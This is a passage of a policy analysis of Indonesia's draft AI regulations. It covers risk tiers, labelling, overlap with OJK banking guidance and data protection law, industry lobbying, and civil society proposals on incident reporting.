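The Perpres and OJK's bank guidance mostly agree. The EU's AI Act also treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the bank would probably reach the same classification under both. The Perpres would add duties for the vendor and the marketplace, which the guidance does not cover, while the guidance gives more detail on how a bank should run such a system.

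Some of the protection would come from the data protection law, which is separate from both texts. That law already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data. It also lets people object to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, with some exceptions for financial supervision.

A conflict could arise over small loans if OJK guidance let banks refuse them automatically, as long as staff reviewed a sample each month, but the Perpres required a person to make every final decision that significantly affects someone's well-being. The Perpres would prevail because it is binding and the OJK text is only guidance. ABNR expects the Perpres to require sector authorities to align their AI rules with it, so OJK would probably revise its guidance.

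OJK could resist, however, because the president has much less control over it than over a ministry. Law 21 of 2011, which created OJK, makes it independent of the government, and a law ranks above a Perpres. If OJK put its position into one of its own binding regulations, it could argue that the president may not tell it how to supervise banks.

In practice, any action would almost certainly come from OJK. The ethics draft sends complaints to the relevant ministry or institution, which for a bank is presumably OJK, and OJK can already punish banks. Komdigi could try an order under Article 40A of the ITE Law, but that would overrule the financial regulator on how banks lend. The roadmap's task force could bring the two together, but Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe it as a coordinating body and mention no power to overrule a regulator. The National AI Ethics Forum that Komdigi may set up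 under Article 13 of the ethics draft also seems to be a coordinating body without that power. A refused applicant would therefore depend mostly on how OJK reads the Perpres.

### The case for leaving detail to the sectors, and the wait it creates

The best argument for the umbrella design is that sector regulators know their own fields better. In October 2026, Nezar warned that mistakes by AI agents authorized to act for a bank could cause heavy losses or even economic chaos, according to Antara News. He also said that a wrong diagnosis in health care could endanger lives. OJK is far better placed than Komdigi to judge whether a bank could absorb the losses, and the health ministry knows more about diagnostic errors. Sector regulators can also update their own guidance without waiting for the president's signature.

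Several sectors have already begun to address AI themselves. Gunadi and colleagues list a 2025 Press Council regulation that calls for human checks on AI-assisted journalism and clear labels on AI-generated content, and a joint decree by seven ministers on AI in education. OJK and the trade ministry have also issued their own texts. They evidently did not need a presidential regulation to do this, but one could set a common minimum and put pressure on the ministries that have done nothing.

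Without a common minimum, sector rules can conflict. Budiman, writing for parliament's research service, warns that each sector could end up with its own standards, aims and ethical framework. ABNR also sees a risk of overlapping authorities, inconsistent standards and gaps. These concerns support having an umbrella regulation, but one with too little detail could leave the same problems, since ten sectors could interpret "fairness" in ten ways.

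The main objection is that people would have to wait for a second round of rules before they got much protection. Riefky said the creative economy ministry, for example, would put national policy into practice across 21 subsectors "once the regulations are issued", according to Antara News. The ministry's plans include guidelines for adopting AI, readiness assessments, controlled trials and training for businesses. Most of this would help companies use AI, but it offers less to an illustrator who objects that a developer trained a model on her drawings.

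The wait could be long, because Article 11 of the ethics draft gives ministries and businesses up to two years to prepare its implementation. If the president signed in January 2027, that period would end in January 2029, the last year of the roadmap. The data protection law is a discouraging precedent. Parliament passed it in 2022, and the government regulation needed to implement it was still being prepared in August 2026, according to Gunadi and colleagues.

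The draft's safeguards bind businesses directly, whether or not their ministry has written its own rules, so the objection goes too far if it means that nothing would apply in the meantime. But because the draft contains no sanctions, enforcement would depend on the powers each regulator already has. A bank customer can turn to OJK, while a job applicant rejected by software has no regulator of comparable strength, and employment is not among the ten priority sectors.

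The drafters could narrow this gap by giving each ministry a deadline for issuing its own rules and writing default rules that apply until it does. As Mondaq describes it, Article 11 moves toward this by giving each ministry two years to "prepare the implementation" of AI ethics, but a ministry could arguably do that without issuing any rules.

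## Rules graded by risk and the wish not to stifle innovation

The ethics draft takes a risk-based approach to AI, which the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) explains as matching legal intervention to the concrete level of risk. Under a uniform rule, the makers of a photo filter and a cancer-screening tool would have to run the same tests, which would be too expensive for the filter or too weak for the screening tool. Voluntary ethics, such as the 2023 circular, avoids that problem because it requires no tests. A risk-based rule is binding, but its duties increase with the harm a system could do.

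Nandini, at Komdigi's Legal Bureau, calls the government's approach "risk-aware", meaning that it promotes AI aggressively but within limits. Beyond this attitude, a risk-based regulation must specify which duties apply to which systems, and the ethics draft does so only in part.

### Three levels

Article 6 of the 27 January 2026 version sets three levels of risk. The table combines the accounts by Mondaq and Makarim & Taira S.

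| Level | What puts AI there | Examples | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | It threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public spaces without a legal basis; social scoring that decides who gets a service | A ban |
| High | It uses "specific" personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, essential public services or other sensitive areas | Medical diagnostic support; credit scoring | Stricter requirements and supervision, including a data protection impact assessment |
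| Low | It poses little or no threat to rights or safety | Chatbots that give office hours; product recommendations in online shops | The minimum safeguards that apply to every business |

"Specific" personal data, under the 2022 data protection law, covers health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data. The sensitive areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to finance.

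The ban on face recognition is weaker than it looks because it covers only uses that have no legal basis. A later rule authorising the police to scan crowds would exempt that scanning from the ban.

The EU's AI Act, the obvious model, has a fourth level between high and low called limited risk, which carries the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Indonesian draft has no such level, so a system whose only danger is that it can deceive people doesn't clearly fit any of the draft's levels.

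Companies would do most of the risk grading themselves. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, businesses identify threats to safety and human rights together with their supervisory authorities, then reduce them through technical safeguards, stress testing and incident reporting. They also fill in periodic questionnaires on how they detect bias, explain decisions and protect privacy. A company has a reason to choose the low level, and none of the three law-firm accounts describes a procedure for when a regulator disagrees.

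Nobody would need a licence before launch. Gunadi and colleagues do not expect formal audits to be required either, but they note that a 2019 government regulation already requires periodic audits and audit trails for "electronic agents", a term that arguably covers AI.

### Labels and the duties announced in August

It is unclear whether the Perpres itself would require labels on AI-generated content. In February, *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) listed labelling among the regulation's obligations. Neither Mondaq nor Makarim & Taira S. mentions a labelling duty in the draft.

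The labelling requirement is more likely to appear in a separate ministerial regulation. Bernama's *Indonesia Drafting Rule To Mandate Labels For AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported in January that Komdigi was drafting one to accompany the two Perpres. AI platforms would have to attach a label or watermark, and content without one would face removal. In October, Prayoga (2026) reported in *Komdigi Kaji Aturan Label Konten AI untuk Cegah Manipulasi Digital* that the ministry was still studying the regulation. A day earlier, Santosa (2026) reported in *Marak Manipulasi Konten Karhutla, Komdigi Dorong Platform Digital Terapkan Label AI* that the ministry was urging platforms to apply labels because manipulated content about forest fires was spreading.

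Nezar Patria argued for labels by citing a fraud in Hong Kong, in which an employee made 15 transfers worth 25 million US dollars after an online meeting with deepfakes of senior colleagues. It is a poor example, because the criminals would have left the label off, and a removal order can't undo a live call. Labels help more with content that honest users make and others pass on without context.

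Nezar set out further duties for high-risk AI on 6 August 2026, as Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, reported:

- Developers assess risks from the design stage onward.
- They make disclosures about their models.
- They notify users and label AI-generated content.

Health care and financial services would get extra safeguards. Nezar also said algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable, which goes further than Gunadi and colleagues expected. He may have been describing a later text, or duties that the government plans to put in other rules.

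The design-stage assessment fits the January draft well, since the draft's safeguards already cover development as well as use. The term "model disclosures" needs a clearer definition, because it could mean publishing a short description of a model, which is a small burden, or handing over details of its training data, which could expose trade secrets.

Nezar was particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out transactions instead of just recommending them. The risk levels don't fit these agents well. The draft lists shopping recommendations as low-risk, but an agent that also places and pays for the order can do more damage with the same underlying model. Such an agent would probably count as high-risk because it uses personal financial data, though its ability to spend the customer's money is the more important change.

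### A photo-editing app and a hospital diagnostic tool

An app that brightens photos would probably be low-risk. Its developer would adopt the minimum safeguards, assess the app and continue doing business.

But the photos show faces. The official explanation of the data protection law gives facial images as an example of biometric data, which is data that can uniquely identify a person. Many of the photos will also show children. Read literally, the draft makes the app high-risk on both grounds, so the developer would need an impact assessment for a tool that adjusts brightness. A lawyer could reply that the app never uses the faces to identify anyone. The draft would be clearer if the risk level depended on what a system does with sensitive data rather than on whether it handles such data.

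Suppose the app can also remove clothes from a picture. Republika's *Deputy Minister Urges Ethical AI Development* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Nezar cited the manipulation of other people's photos as a misuse of AI. The feature surely violates someone's rights, but it's unclear whether the ban covers it, because the test for unacceptable risk refers to the safety of *users*, and the victim is usually not the user.

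Mondaq describes the risk levels as applying to uses of AI, so within one app, brightening a photo could be low-risk and undressing the person in it banned. Makarim & Taira S. describe the levels as applying to systems, in which case the whole app would get a single level.

If only high-risk systems must label their output, as Nezar's list implies, a low-risk photo app could produce convincing fakes without marking them. The planned ministerial regulation would close that gap if it covered all AI-generated content, but the ministry would still have to decide whether a brightened photo counts. The 2026 trade regulation already requires online sellers who generate product pictures with the app to tell customers.

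The hospital tool is easier to classify. It looks for tumours in scans and is high-risk because it uses health data, and Makarim & Taira S. list medical diagnostic support as an example. The developer and the hospital would both need safeguards, an impact assessment would cover the patients' data, and a doctor would make the diagnosis. Under Nezar's plan, the developer would also assess the risks before building the tool, such as the risk that it would miss more tumours in patients scanned on older machines.

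The difficult question is whom to notify. The draft defines a user as someone who interacts with the system directly, which here means the radiologist. The patient, whose health is at stake, does not use the software. A duty to notify "users" could therefore be met by telling the radiologist, who already knows, without telling the patient.

The draft's exemption for non-commercial testing and research would let a university hospital try the tool on real patients without the self-assessment and sector reports. Other health and data protection rules would still apply, but the drafters should say when a trial ends and ordinary care begins, especially if doctors act on the results.

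### What the minister has said about innovation

Meutya Hafid's remarks on innovation are more cautious than her officials'. In ANTARA's *Menkomdigi ingatkan pengembangan AI harus kreatif & bertanggung jawab*, an undated report probably from 2025, she called for creative, innovative and responsible AI. She was proud of young Indonesians' work but acknowledged that the country still imports much of the core technology. She also wanted thorough oversight to prevent copyright violations, and considered Europe one of the best models because it balances innovation with supervision.

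Before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, Meutya Hafid came closer to arguing that rules help innovation. She said the right regulation would give Indonesia more opportunities to take part in the global AI ecosystem, according to ANTARA's *Menkomdigi hadiri langsung AI Action Summit Paris*. This is plausible for companies that want to sell to foreign hospitals or banks, which may ask for evidence of safety, but only if those buyers trust Indonesian checks.

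At the BRAVO 500 Summit in June 2026 she put safety first: "An innovation must be built around frameworks that prioritize public safety." ANTARA (2026) also reported her four foundations for AI governance:

- transparent digital governance
- reliable digital infrastructure
- secure and integrated data management
- a competitive pool of digital talent

Infrastructure and talent are mostly matters for investment, and none of the four helps to decide how strict a rule should be.

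CNN Indonesia reported that she also cited her meeting with Yoshua Bengio in arguing for regulation. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is best known in policy circles for warning that very capable AI systems could escape human control. The ethics draft does little to address that danger, because it sorts AI by use and by data and has no level for general-purpose models whose abilities are themselves the risk. The EU's law has separate duties for such models.

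She has kept to the same theme since. In September 2026 she told the US chargé d'affaires, Joy Sakurai, "Technology must benefit the public", according to RRI's *Indonesia Enhances AI Cooperation and Child Safety Online with United States* (2026). *Meutya Hafid Dorong Pengembangan AI yang Berdampak Nyata bagi Masyarakat* (Prayoga, 2026) reported a similar call for AI with real benefits for society. In October she spoke about protecting children as Indonesia joined an international child safety coalition, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bicara Perlindungan Anak di Tengah Laju Perkembangan AI* (2026).

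The more confident promises came from three of her officials:

- Ismail, the ministry's secretary general, told a forum in Tokyo in March 2026 that the regulation would set a clear framework "while ensuring innovation continues to thrive", ANTARA reported.
- Edwin Hidayat Abdullah called the rules an "enabler" rather than a matter of compliance, according to Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026).
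- Nezar Patria said in August that "One-size-fits-all regulation crushes innovation for low-risk AI" and also fails to make high-risk systems safe enough.

As evidence, Edwin said that about 80 per cent of Indonesians use AI, but that its contribution to higher productivity is only around 13 per cent. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that a lack of rules is holding productivity back. Poor training or slow internet connections could have the same effect.

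### Would only high-risk developers pay?

Nezar's remark contains the best argument that regulation need not stifle innovation. Most AI systems do little harm, so they would be classed as low-risk and carry few duties. The main burden would fall on developers whose systems could seriously hurt people, and a responsible developer of a diagnostic tool would test it even if no rule required it.

The January draft only partly fits this argument. Low-risk businesses still have to adopt safeguards on all eight minimum matters and assess their own systems. This would be little work for a large platform, but it might take a two-person company weeks. The high-risk level is also very wide. A household budgeting app uses personal financial data, and a spelling game may hold children's data, so a literal reading puts both in the same level as the cancer tool. Besides the developer, the hospital that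 buys the tool has duties as its operator.

Some of these costs, however, would exist even without a Perpres, since the data protection law already requires impact assessments. Businesses would also have two years to prepare. The January draft probably wouldn't stifle much innovation, mainly because it requires so little. The duties that Nezar described in August would protect people better but also cost more.

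According to Kuniawan, experts broadly welcomed the framework in February 2026 but warned that unclear definitions of risk, overlapping compliance duties and unresolved enforcement authority could undermine it. Observers spoke of an "execution gap" between the government's ambitions and the readiness of its institutions.

The photo app supports the warning about definitions. The draft's appendix gives examples and sector rules can add more, but examples help with systems that resemble them, and a company with a new product needs a test it can apply. The EU has a similar difficulty even with a much longer law. Gil Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the EU law's risk pyramid doesn't classify every AI system, and uses a decision diagram to work out which rules apply. Indonesia could publish a short series of yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the use is banned and ending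 with the duties that apply. That would cost the government very little and help small companies most.

Overlapping duties are a problem for the hospital, which could face a data protection assessment, an AI self-assessment and whatever the health ministry adds. The obvious remedy is to accept one document for all three where the questions are the same. Published accounts of the draft don't mention such an arrangement or anything that would prevent it.

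The warning about enforcement is the hardest to answer. The draft has no express sanctions, yet a Makarim & Taira S. chart of the monitoring process includes the "Imposition of Sanctions", apparently for companies that take no corrective action. The chart doesn't show who would impose them or under which law. Unless that is resolved, careless companies would save money by not complying while careful ones paid for compliance, which would be bad for both innovation and safety.

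### Pressure from American companies

On 11 June 2026, Meutya said Komdigi was still consulting several US companies and adjusting the draft to balance innovation with public protection, Harian Jogja reported. Later that month, Juwita's article described the government as under pressure from US Big Tech. The Jakarta Post tagged the article with the names of Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM. It is not clear which clauses the companies objected to or whether the ministry changed any.

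Consultation is reasonable in itself, because these companies know how their systems work and a badly worded duty could be impossible to carry out. For example, a small Indonesian developer that builds its product on an American model cannot disclose training data it has never seen. The duty to disclose has to fall on the model's supplier, and the ministry needs to know what the supplier can provide.

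The companies also have a strong bargaining position, because Indonesia imports much of its core AI technology and the ministry wants the two Perpres to attract investment in talent and infrastructure. A supplier can hint that strict rules would drive that investment elsewhere. The companies' argument about cost is weak, though, because firms of this size can afford an impact assessment far more easily than an Indonesian start-up can. The ministry could dispel much of the suspicion by publishing the companies' written comments with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

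### The civil society proposals on incident reporting

Indonesian campaigners pressed in the other direction in September 2026. Ramzy M., of the digital rights group SAFEnet, wrote a position paper with contributors from several organisations, including EngageMedia and the press freedom lawyers LBH Pers. It responds to rules on how people report harm from AI, which Komdigi is preparing under the ethics draft. The paper cites a monitoring project that has recorded at least 123 incidents affecting 162 people since 2022.

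In the government's text, users may complain to a director general at Komdigi or directly to the company, and must provide their identity, a description and supporting evidence. With the draft's narrow definition of a user, a patient harmed by the diagnostic tool might not qualify. The campaigners would let anyone whom an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, make a report, either alone or through an organisation. Their other proposals include:

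- **Deadlines.** A company would acknowledge a report within 24 hours, give a substantive reply within ten working days and resolve the matter within 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days.
- **Serious incidents.** A company would report deaths, grave injuries and large-scale harm to the director general within 72 hours of learning of them, without waiting for a complaint.
- **Records.** It would keep logs for at least five years, including inputs, outputs and the version of the model.
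- **Human review.** People could ask for a competent person to review a decision that significantly affects them, and would get a written answer within 14 days.
- **Redress.** If a report proved correct, the company would have 90 days to fix the system and reverse the decision. Victims could also sue.

Ramzy M. says incident reporting is meant to gather evidence, not to weaken or slow innovation. This is a good reply to the cost objection. Companies would largely choose their own risk levels, and reports of actual harm are one of the few ways a regulator could learn that they chose wrongly. If several hospitals reported that an AI tool had missed the same kind of tumour, the developer could correct it before more patients were harmed.

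The proposals' main weakness is that most of them are not graded by risk. Apart from the 72-hour rule, which depends on the severity of the harm, they apply to every business, and the proposed definition of a business includes individuals. A student who runs a free photo app would need a public complaints system with an offline channel and a 24-hour response. The logging rule could also cause harm, because keeping every input for five years would mean storing private photos and patients' scans long after anyone needed them. This is hard to reconcile with data protection and would give hackers more to steal.

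The drafters could keep the wider right to complain and the 72-hour rule for everyone, and reserve the short deadlines and detailed logs for high-risk systems. The photo app would usually need to record only the time, the model version and the type of edit. The hospital already keeps scans in its medical records, so its AI log could refer to them instead of storing copies.
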